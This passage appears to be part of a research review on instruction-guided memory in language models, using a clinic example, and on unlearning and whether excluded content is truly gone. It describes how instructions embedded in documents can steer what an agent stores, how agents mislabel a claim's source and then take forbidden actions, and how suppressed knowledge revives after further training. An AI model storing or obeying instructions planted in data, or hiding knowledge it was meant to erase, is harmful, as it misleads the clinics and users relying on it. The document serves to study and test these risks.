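|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 94.8% | 4.6% | 94.8% | 9.6% |
| Reason only | 87.9% | 12.4% | 80.6% | 23.2% |
| Written by Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 8.2% | 91.4% | 9.1% |

The written instruction restored about 70% of the accuracy GNM had lost and reversed about half of the increase in Leak. It helped fine-tuned ICL even more, returning its Leak to the level for explicit instructions. The two systems then differed on Leak by less than one percentage point, or about six answers on the 646 excluded questions. GNM's tolerance of vague wording is therefore less valuable if a small extra step can remove the vagueness first.

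The results depended on the prompt that told Llama 3 8B how to write an instruction. This prompt specified the form of the instruction and gave examples on topics that weren't in the test. With a fully generic prompt, the model tended to write instructions to remember everything, and both systems did worse, although GNM's performance dropped less. In the specific prompt, the researchers had in effect already decided that a good instruction picks out one topic, so the model only had to work out which one. A clinic that automated this step would have to make similar decisions in its own prompt, and the outcome would depend on those decisions as much as on the memory.

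### Who may set the instruction

The experiment raises the question of who should control what a system learns. Bennett and colleagues allow instructions to come from users, the system's designers, a standing policy or an automated component that infers the goal. Users know which parts of their lives they want an assistant to remember, and the clinic's doctors know which doses are out of date. A standing policy saves staff from writing the same instruction for every transcript.

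In deployed assistants, software often selects what to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues note that ChatGPT may extract memories after each turn of a conversation, and Claude may do so at the end of a session. Users could have a larger role in this selection. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built from anonymised records of real users' activity, found that plain-language directives from users had strong potential for steering recommendations. Adding a memory module had less predictable effects, increasing over-personalisation in some models and reducing it in others.

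These sources can disagree. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's agent to remember that she takes two tablets instead of one, but the clinic's policy is not to learn dosing information from conversations. GNM takes a learning instruction as input, but not the identity or rank of the person who wrote it, so the surrounding software would have to decide which instruction to pass on.

Researchers have studied similar disagreements in ordinary conversation under the name *instruction hierarchy*. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a system message outranks a user's message, which outranks a tool's output. The paper criticises schemes with so few fixed levels. A clinic, for example, would need more, because doctors, nurses, patients and relatives don't all have the same authority over a patient's record.

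Models also don't follow the instruction hierarchy reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give too much weight to a lower-priority request and let it override the system's instruction. Such an error at the write step could affect every later answer.

It would be safer for ordinary software to settle priorities before anything reaches the model. For example, the clinic could let patients add exclusions to those in its policy but not remove any, and then combine them all into one instruction. GNM would still have to follow the combined instruction. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied how well a system carries out a given instruction. They leave instructions that are unclear, or that conflict across sources or over time, to future work.

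### When stored content conflicts

Information that a system has already stored can also conflict. An instruction not to learn doses from a transcript applies only to that transcript, so if the current protocol states the same dose, the system should learn it from the protocol. But if a patient's conversation and the protocol give different doses and the system was allowed to learn both, it needs a rule for choosing between them.

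The simplest rule is to prefer the newest entry. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) numbers its facts in order and tells agents to follow this rule. In the clinic, however, it would let a patient's remark today override a protocol from last month. The method in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) first prefers a team's memories to an individual's, then valid entries to outdated ones, and uses age only to break any remaining tie. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, also tests whether an agent resolves conflicts by an established order of authority rather than by recency.

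Sometimes a model should not pick a single answer. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases in which a user's stored memories have no single correct reading. In 227 of them, sources such as the user's own account and an official record contradict each other. The answering prompt in *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tells the model to name contested sources and say that they disagree.

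All these rules depend on an entry's source, and most also depend on its date. A text store can keep this information next to each note. GNM's long-term store groups vectors by document, so software could attach a source and a date to each group. The model would still need a way to use the sources and dates when it answers, which its training didn't provide.

### Documents that contain instructions

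A document may contain sentences that tell the reader what to remember or do. In the experiment with machine-written instructions, the user's closing remark determined what the system learned, as intended. That makes sense when the user wrote the conversation, but if the same method processed web pages or letters from outside the clinic, whoever wrote them could influence what the system learned.

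*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their sources, describes a known risk that untrusted pages and documents can enter an agent's memory, remain there unnoticed and affect its later behaviour. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to ignore instructions embedded in data, one of several methods that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists. GNM's markers separate the learning instruction from the document, but Bennett and colleagues did not test whether a competing instruction inside the document could change what GNM stores.

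The problem can arise without an attacker. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how agents lose track of who said something when they turn a conversation into notes. If a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, the agent may write "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had said so. It may also record an external procedure as a standing rule. The researchers built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, which came from the user in one and from a source with no authority to settle the matter in the other.

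Researchers tested seven ways of writing notes with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some notes gave a claim more authority than its source allowed. The other combination left out every claim from the unauthorised sources. On average, the systems gave too much authority to 17.8% of these claims, kept 8.2% with the source's limits intact and omitted the rest.

Leaving claims out of the notes hid much of the problem. When Zhan and colleagues required one of the note-writing methods to keep the claims, the share given too much authority rose to 55.8%. Adding an explicit instruction at the write step to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed reduced that share to 9.9%.

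The missing information affected what agents did later. When a note didn't include its source, models could not tell forbidden actions from authorised ones, and took the same action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it. Mentioning the source in the text of the note reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%, while adding a separate label showing what the note could authorise reduced them to 5.8%. In a complete system that assigned these labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

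Agents can also lose limits on how information may be used when they pass it to one another. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites work that traces how this happens to privacy-related restrictions. If a clinic's agent passes a patient's preference to a booking agent without the patient's instruction to use it only for meals, the booking agent has no way to know about that limit.

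## Whether excluded content is absent or only unspoken

Suppose two copies of the clinic's system read the same transcript with an instruction not to learn the doses. One stores nothing about the old dose, while the other stores it but has learned to answer as if it hadn't. Both tell patients the current dose, so they get the same score on a test made up only of direct questions.

The difference matters because an unusual question or further training might bring out the stored dose, so the second system is less safe than its score suggests. Someone who copied the system's memory might also be able to extract the dose. Storing private information, such as a passport number, breaks the instruction even if the system never repeats it.

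*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes knowledge as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if no such input can. By this rule, standard unlearning methods erase knowledge, even though light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. A stricter rule would count the recoverable knowledge as still present. The looser rule may be enough if nobody outside the clinic can train the model or copy its memory.

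### What GNM's training rewards

The loss scores only answers, so it doesn't reward GNM for leaving excluded content out of the memory. Lack of space doesn't force GNM to drop any facts either, because it writes about 34 million numbers for a list of at most eight short facts. Bennett and colleagues nevertheless partly credit GNM's results to the information bottleneck of a compressed memory. They ran three analyses to find out how the instruction affects the memory.

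### Training without a gradient through the write step

Bennett and colleagues trained another copy of GNM with the same data, settings and random seed, but blocked the gradient from passing through the write step. This ablated model still received every document and instruction and could learn to read its memory better, but it had no training signal for improving what it wrote.

The ablated model lost nearly all of GNM's gains over the original MEMORYLLM on both benchmarks, with most of the loss in selectivity. Training only the read step is therefore not enough. The read and write steps share the same weights, so this training could still change how the ablated model wrote, but nothing steered those changes towards better memories.

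This result shows that GNM learned to write to memory differently, but not what it writes. GNM could leave "quarterback" out of the memory, or it could store the word with a mark that means "don't use this". The gradient through the write step could train either behaviour, and blocking that gradient would keep GNM from learning either one.

There is some reason to think GNM leaves the word out. If it stored the fact with a mark, the model would have to ignore it at the read step, much as the fine-tuned ICL system has to ignore text in its prompt. That system was much less selective than GNM in the fact tests. However, a mark trained for this purpose may be easier for the model to follow than a sentence in a prompt.

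### The direction of the stored vectors

Bennett and colleagues also examined the stored vectors themselves. For each benchmark they built 200 documents, each with one permitted item and one excluded item. At every layer ℓ they computed

cos(Δ_ℓ, h_ℓ(permitted) − h_ℓ(excluded))

Δ_ℓ is the average of the 256 new memory vectors at that layer. The other two vectors are the hidden states at the last token of each item while the model processes the document. The cosine is positive if the average memory vector points more towards the permitted item, and near zero if it favours neither.

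In both benchmarks, GNM's memory was significantly more aligned with the permitted item from the middle layers on. The ablated model showed no significant alignment with either item. The instruction therefore shifts what GNM writes to memory toward the permitted item.

However, the cosine compares the two items and doesn't measure how much of either is in the memory. Let u, v and w be perpendicular vectors of length 1, where u represents the permitted item, v the excluded item and w something unrelated, such as the document's format. Two very different memories then get the same score:

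| Average memory vector | Excluded item | Cosine with u − v |
|---|---|---|
| u + ½v | Half as strong as the permitted item | 0.32 |
| u + 2w | Absent | 0.32 |

Averaging can also hide an excluded item. If only one of the 256 vectors encoded the item, it would contribute little to the average, but the read step attends to each vector separately and could still find it. This could happen in GNM because a document with two items is probably short enough for the hidden state at the excluded word to be one of the 256.

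In the early layers, a hidden state usually still identifies its own word. GNM showed no clear preference for the permitted item in those layers, although the read step uses the memory at every layer. The early layers of the memory could therefore contain the excluded word even if the later layers contain little information about it.

### Swapping layers

To find which layers the selectivity depends on, Bennett and colleagues replaced GNM's layers one at a time with the corresponding layers of the ablated model and tested the result on new examples. Swapping layers 5 to 14 reduced selectivity but left accuracy largely intact. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the alignment measure because it involved changing the model and observing the effect.

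Bennett and colleagues hypothesize that layers 5 to 14 form a representation of the learning instruction, and that layers 15 to 31 use it to align the memory with the permitted item. This is consistent with their finding that the alignment appears only after the layers that matter for selectivity.

The experiment doesn't locate the excluded content either. The same layers also process questions at the read step, and the paper describes no swap limited to either step. If layers 5 to 14 helped the model recognise a "don't use this" mark in its memory, swapping them could have the same effect. A tester could separate the two explanations by swapping the layers only while the model writes, then restoring them before it answers. Single swaps can also miss layers that do the same job, because one can make up for the loss of another.

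### What the GNM tests leave out

Bennett and colleagues asked the model to complete a phrase about a fact or to choose among four replies. They repeated questions later in a sequence to measure how long the memory lasted, but didn't ask follow-up questions or approach an excluded fact indirectly. They didn't train a classifier to recover excluded items from the stored vectors. They also didn't test whether further training, after the model had written a document, brought excluded items back.

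In the main preference test, excluded content had little apparent influence on GNM's answers, but the memory could still contain it.

### Knowledge that returns after further training

Machine unlearning provides better evidence on how far a model's outputs can be trusted to show that content is absent. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an otherwise identical model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model now behaved like one that had never seen the Korean text.

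Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, and the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. An arithmetic experiment, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division, had a similar result. When they instead trained a randomly initialised model to match the oracle, that model had no earlier knowledge of Korean in its weights to recover, and it later learned Korean at about the oracle's speed.

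GNM's training has a similar target for excluded content. The oracle experiment shows that a model can match such a target almost perfectly and still retain what it was meant to lose. But the bilingual model had learned a whole language before its training suppressed it, while GNM writes each memory from scratch. Faster learning also doesn't prove that particular facts survived, because general familiarity with Korean text would also speed up learning.

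Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether individual facts came back in 398 public models. The models had learned question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors and then unlearned some of these authors through one of eight methods. The researchers compared them with a reference model trained without the unlearned authors.

They asked questions that pointed to an unlearned author without giving the name, and kept the cases in which the model didn't produce any part of it. For these cases, they converted hidden states from the model's middle and later layers into ranked lists of words. If A is the share of questions for which part of the name appeared in the top ten, a model's score is

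(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

A score of 0 means the name is no more accessible than in the reference model, and 1 means it is as accessible as before unlearning. The median was 0.69, and the names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in the reference model. Most of the models had therefore stopped producing the names without losing them internally.

Song and colleagues then trained some of these models on questions and answers about a few of the unlearned authors and tested them on the others. They gave the reference model the same training so they could subtract what a model without the old knowledge would gain. Models with higher scores before this training recovered more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.35 overall and 0.45 among models unlearned with the same method. These higher-scoring models also needed fewer training steps to recover.

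The score did no better than chance at predicting whether a particular fact would return. A similar reading of GNM's hidden states might show the clinic that its system retains excluded content in general, but the clinic couldn't use it to confirm that a particular dose was gone.

Some models barely recovered anything. Song and colleagues used a separate test, which transfers hidden states between models, to pick out versions with deep and shallow deletion:

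| Unlearning method | Facts revived after deep deletion | Facts revived after shallow deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, which raises the loss on unwanted text and lowers it on the rest | 2.5% | 80.0% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 69.5% |

The same method can therefore remove knowledge or suppress it, depending on how engineers apply it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports a method that largely prevented recovery. After further training on other material, its model correctly answered 3% of the questions about unlearned topics, while the closest competitor levelled off at 23%. In a harder test, 1,000 steps of training on two of the five unlearned topics raised accuracy on the other three to 15%.

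Unlearned content can return without an attacker. *BLUR* (2025) found that training on harmless text partly reversed unlearning, more so when the text overlapped more with the unlearned material. A clinic that kept its memory files but gave the model some routine training might bring back excluded content by accident.

Song and colleagues tried to remove excluded content by adding a penalty to the training loss, based on their own score for how detectable the content was. The strongest penalty lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that later revived rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. These figures come from only three training runs per setting, but they suggest that the penalty made the knowledge harder to detect without removing it. If engineers trained GNM against a classifier, they would need a different test to find out whether the content was gone.

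### Testing internal representations

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses two bounds to argue that a model's outputs don't limit how much information its hidden states contain. The amount of information about a sensitive fact that reaches the output can be very small if the model's last stage is insensitive to that fact. The amount in the hidden states depends on the earlier layers and can stay well above zero whatever the last stage does.

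Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs by fine-tuning and examined hidden states directly. They trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones, using the hidden states at layer 35 of a 70-billion-parameter model and 200 true and false multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They then applied it to the implanted falsehoods. Except for the most absurd claims, it classified most of the falsehoods as true and the facts they contradicted as false.

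The classifier gave similar results when the falsehood was only in the prompt, although prompted models gave up such claims much more readily. It therefore detected that the model was treating a claim as true at that moment, but did not measure how firmly the model would hold to it.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. They also used 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a classifier on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. After training on examples that included implanted falsehoods, the classifier could identify most of the other implanted falsehoods as false. It missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's training data ended.

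Whether an implanted falsehood looked like genuine knowledge therefore depended on the classifier. A classifier can also succeed by detecting something other than disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their classifier used this difference.

Testing whether GNM's stored vectors contain the excluded word at all would need a different classifier. A tester could write many documents in which the excluded line gives a player one of 20 positions, chosen at random, and train a classifier to predict the position from the stored vectors. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so a much higher score on new documents would show that the memory contains the excluded content.

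A score of 5% would be weaker evidence, because a better classifier might still succeed. In experiments with small networks, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that stronger classifiers could still detect a feature after training had suppressed it in the output. It doesn't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

### When permitted facts imply the excluded one

Even a perfect filter at the write step can leave a system able to work out the excluded content. Suppose one of the clinic's documents has these three lines:

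- The pharmacy bills this drug in packs of 28 tablets of 500 mg.
- Each patient finishes a pack in 7 days and is billed for another.
- Patients take 2,000 mg a day.

The learning instruction is to learn the billing facts and ignore the dose. A perfect filter keeps the first two lines and drops the third, but the model can still calculate the dose:

28 × 500 mg ÷ 7 days = 2,000 mg a day

Information theory gives the general limit. Write P for the permitted facts, E for the excluded fact and M for the memory. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If the model can recover every permitted fact from its memory, then

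I(M; E) ≥ I(P; E)

In the example, the billing facts completely determine the dose, so the right side already includes all the information about the dose. Any write step that brings the memory below this limit loses some of the permitted content.

More often, permitted facts make an excluded fact likely without proving it. For example, a system might be allowed to learn about a clinic's appointments but not its diagnoses. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 1,000 patients have cancer. Nine of the ten see an oncologist every month, and so do 11 patients without cancer. If the system knows that a patient has these monthly appointments, the probability that she has cancer rises from 1% to 45% (9 in 20).

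To prevent such inferences, the clinic would have to exclude more than the fact it wants to protect. In the first example, it could exclude the pack size or the time between packs, but the system would then learn less about billing.

Indirect questions are an important part of any test. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered unlearned knowledge more easily than direct questions did. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the model still stores the fact or infers it from other facts it was allowed to keep.

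### Comparing with a system that never saw the text

A system that had never received the third line about the drug could also calculate the dose, so checking whether a system can produce the excluded fact is not enough. The tester has to compare the system with the same system after an update from a document without the excluded text. Bennett and colleagues instead compared GNM's answers with those it gave from an empty memory, which also lacks the permitted content.

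To run this test on GNM, a tester could write three versions of one document into identical copies of the memory, each with the instruction to learn only the facts about continents:

| Version | Line about Jesper Olsen | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | He plays as quarterback | The system under test |
| Cut | None | The system that never saw the excluded text |
| Changed | He plays as goalkeeper | A control of nearly the same length as the original |

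The changed version is necessary because deleting a line moves the rest of the text, which could by itself alter the stored vectors. The software should also overwrite the same old vectors in each copy, since GNM normally chooses them at random. If the instruction worked perfectly, the memory wouldn't depend on whether the document had "quarterback" or "goalkeeper".

The tester would then ask each copy direct questions about Olsen's position, rephrase and repeat them, and ask indirect questions, such as what equipment he needs for a match. Comparing the probabilities of all the answers would be better than comparing only the top answer, because "quarterback" could become more likely without overtaking "midfielder". Any advantage of the original over the cut version can't come from inference, because both contain the same permitted facts.

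Next, the tester would apply the classifier to the stored vectors from many such documents. With 20 possible positions and 1,000 test documents, random guessing would usually score between 3.6% and 6.4%. A score of 8% would be evidence of a trace in the memory, even if none appeared in the answers.

In the last step, the tester would train the model to answer questions about excluded facts from other documents, using the stored memories of those documents, and then ask about Olsen again. This training could teach the model to read content that it had previously left unused. The copy with the cut version would get the same training, as the reference model did in the experiment by Song and colleagues. If the model answered "quarterback" only with the original memory, GNM must have stored that fact.

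If the memory passed all of these tests, it probably wouldn't contain the excluded content in a usable form, though a stronger method might still find some. That may be good enough for outdated doses. For passport numbers, it would be safer to delete the numbers before the model receives the text, because the memory can't store a number that never reached it. The clinic would then only have to check the filtered text for missed numbers.
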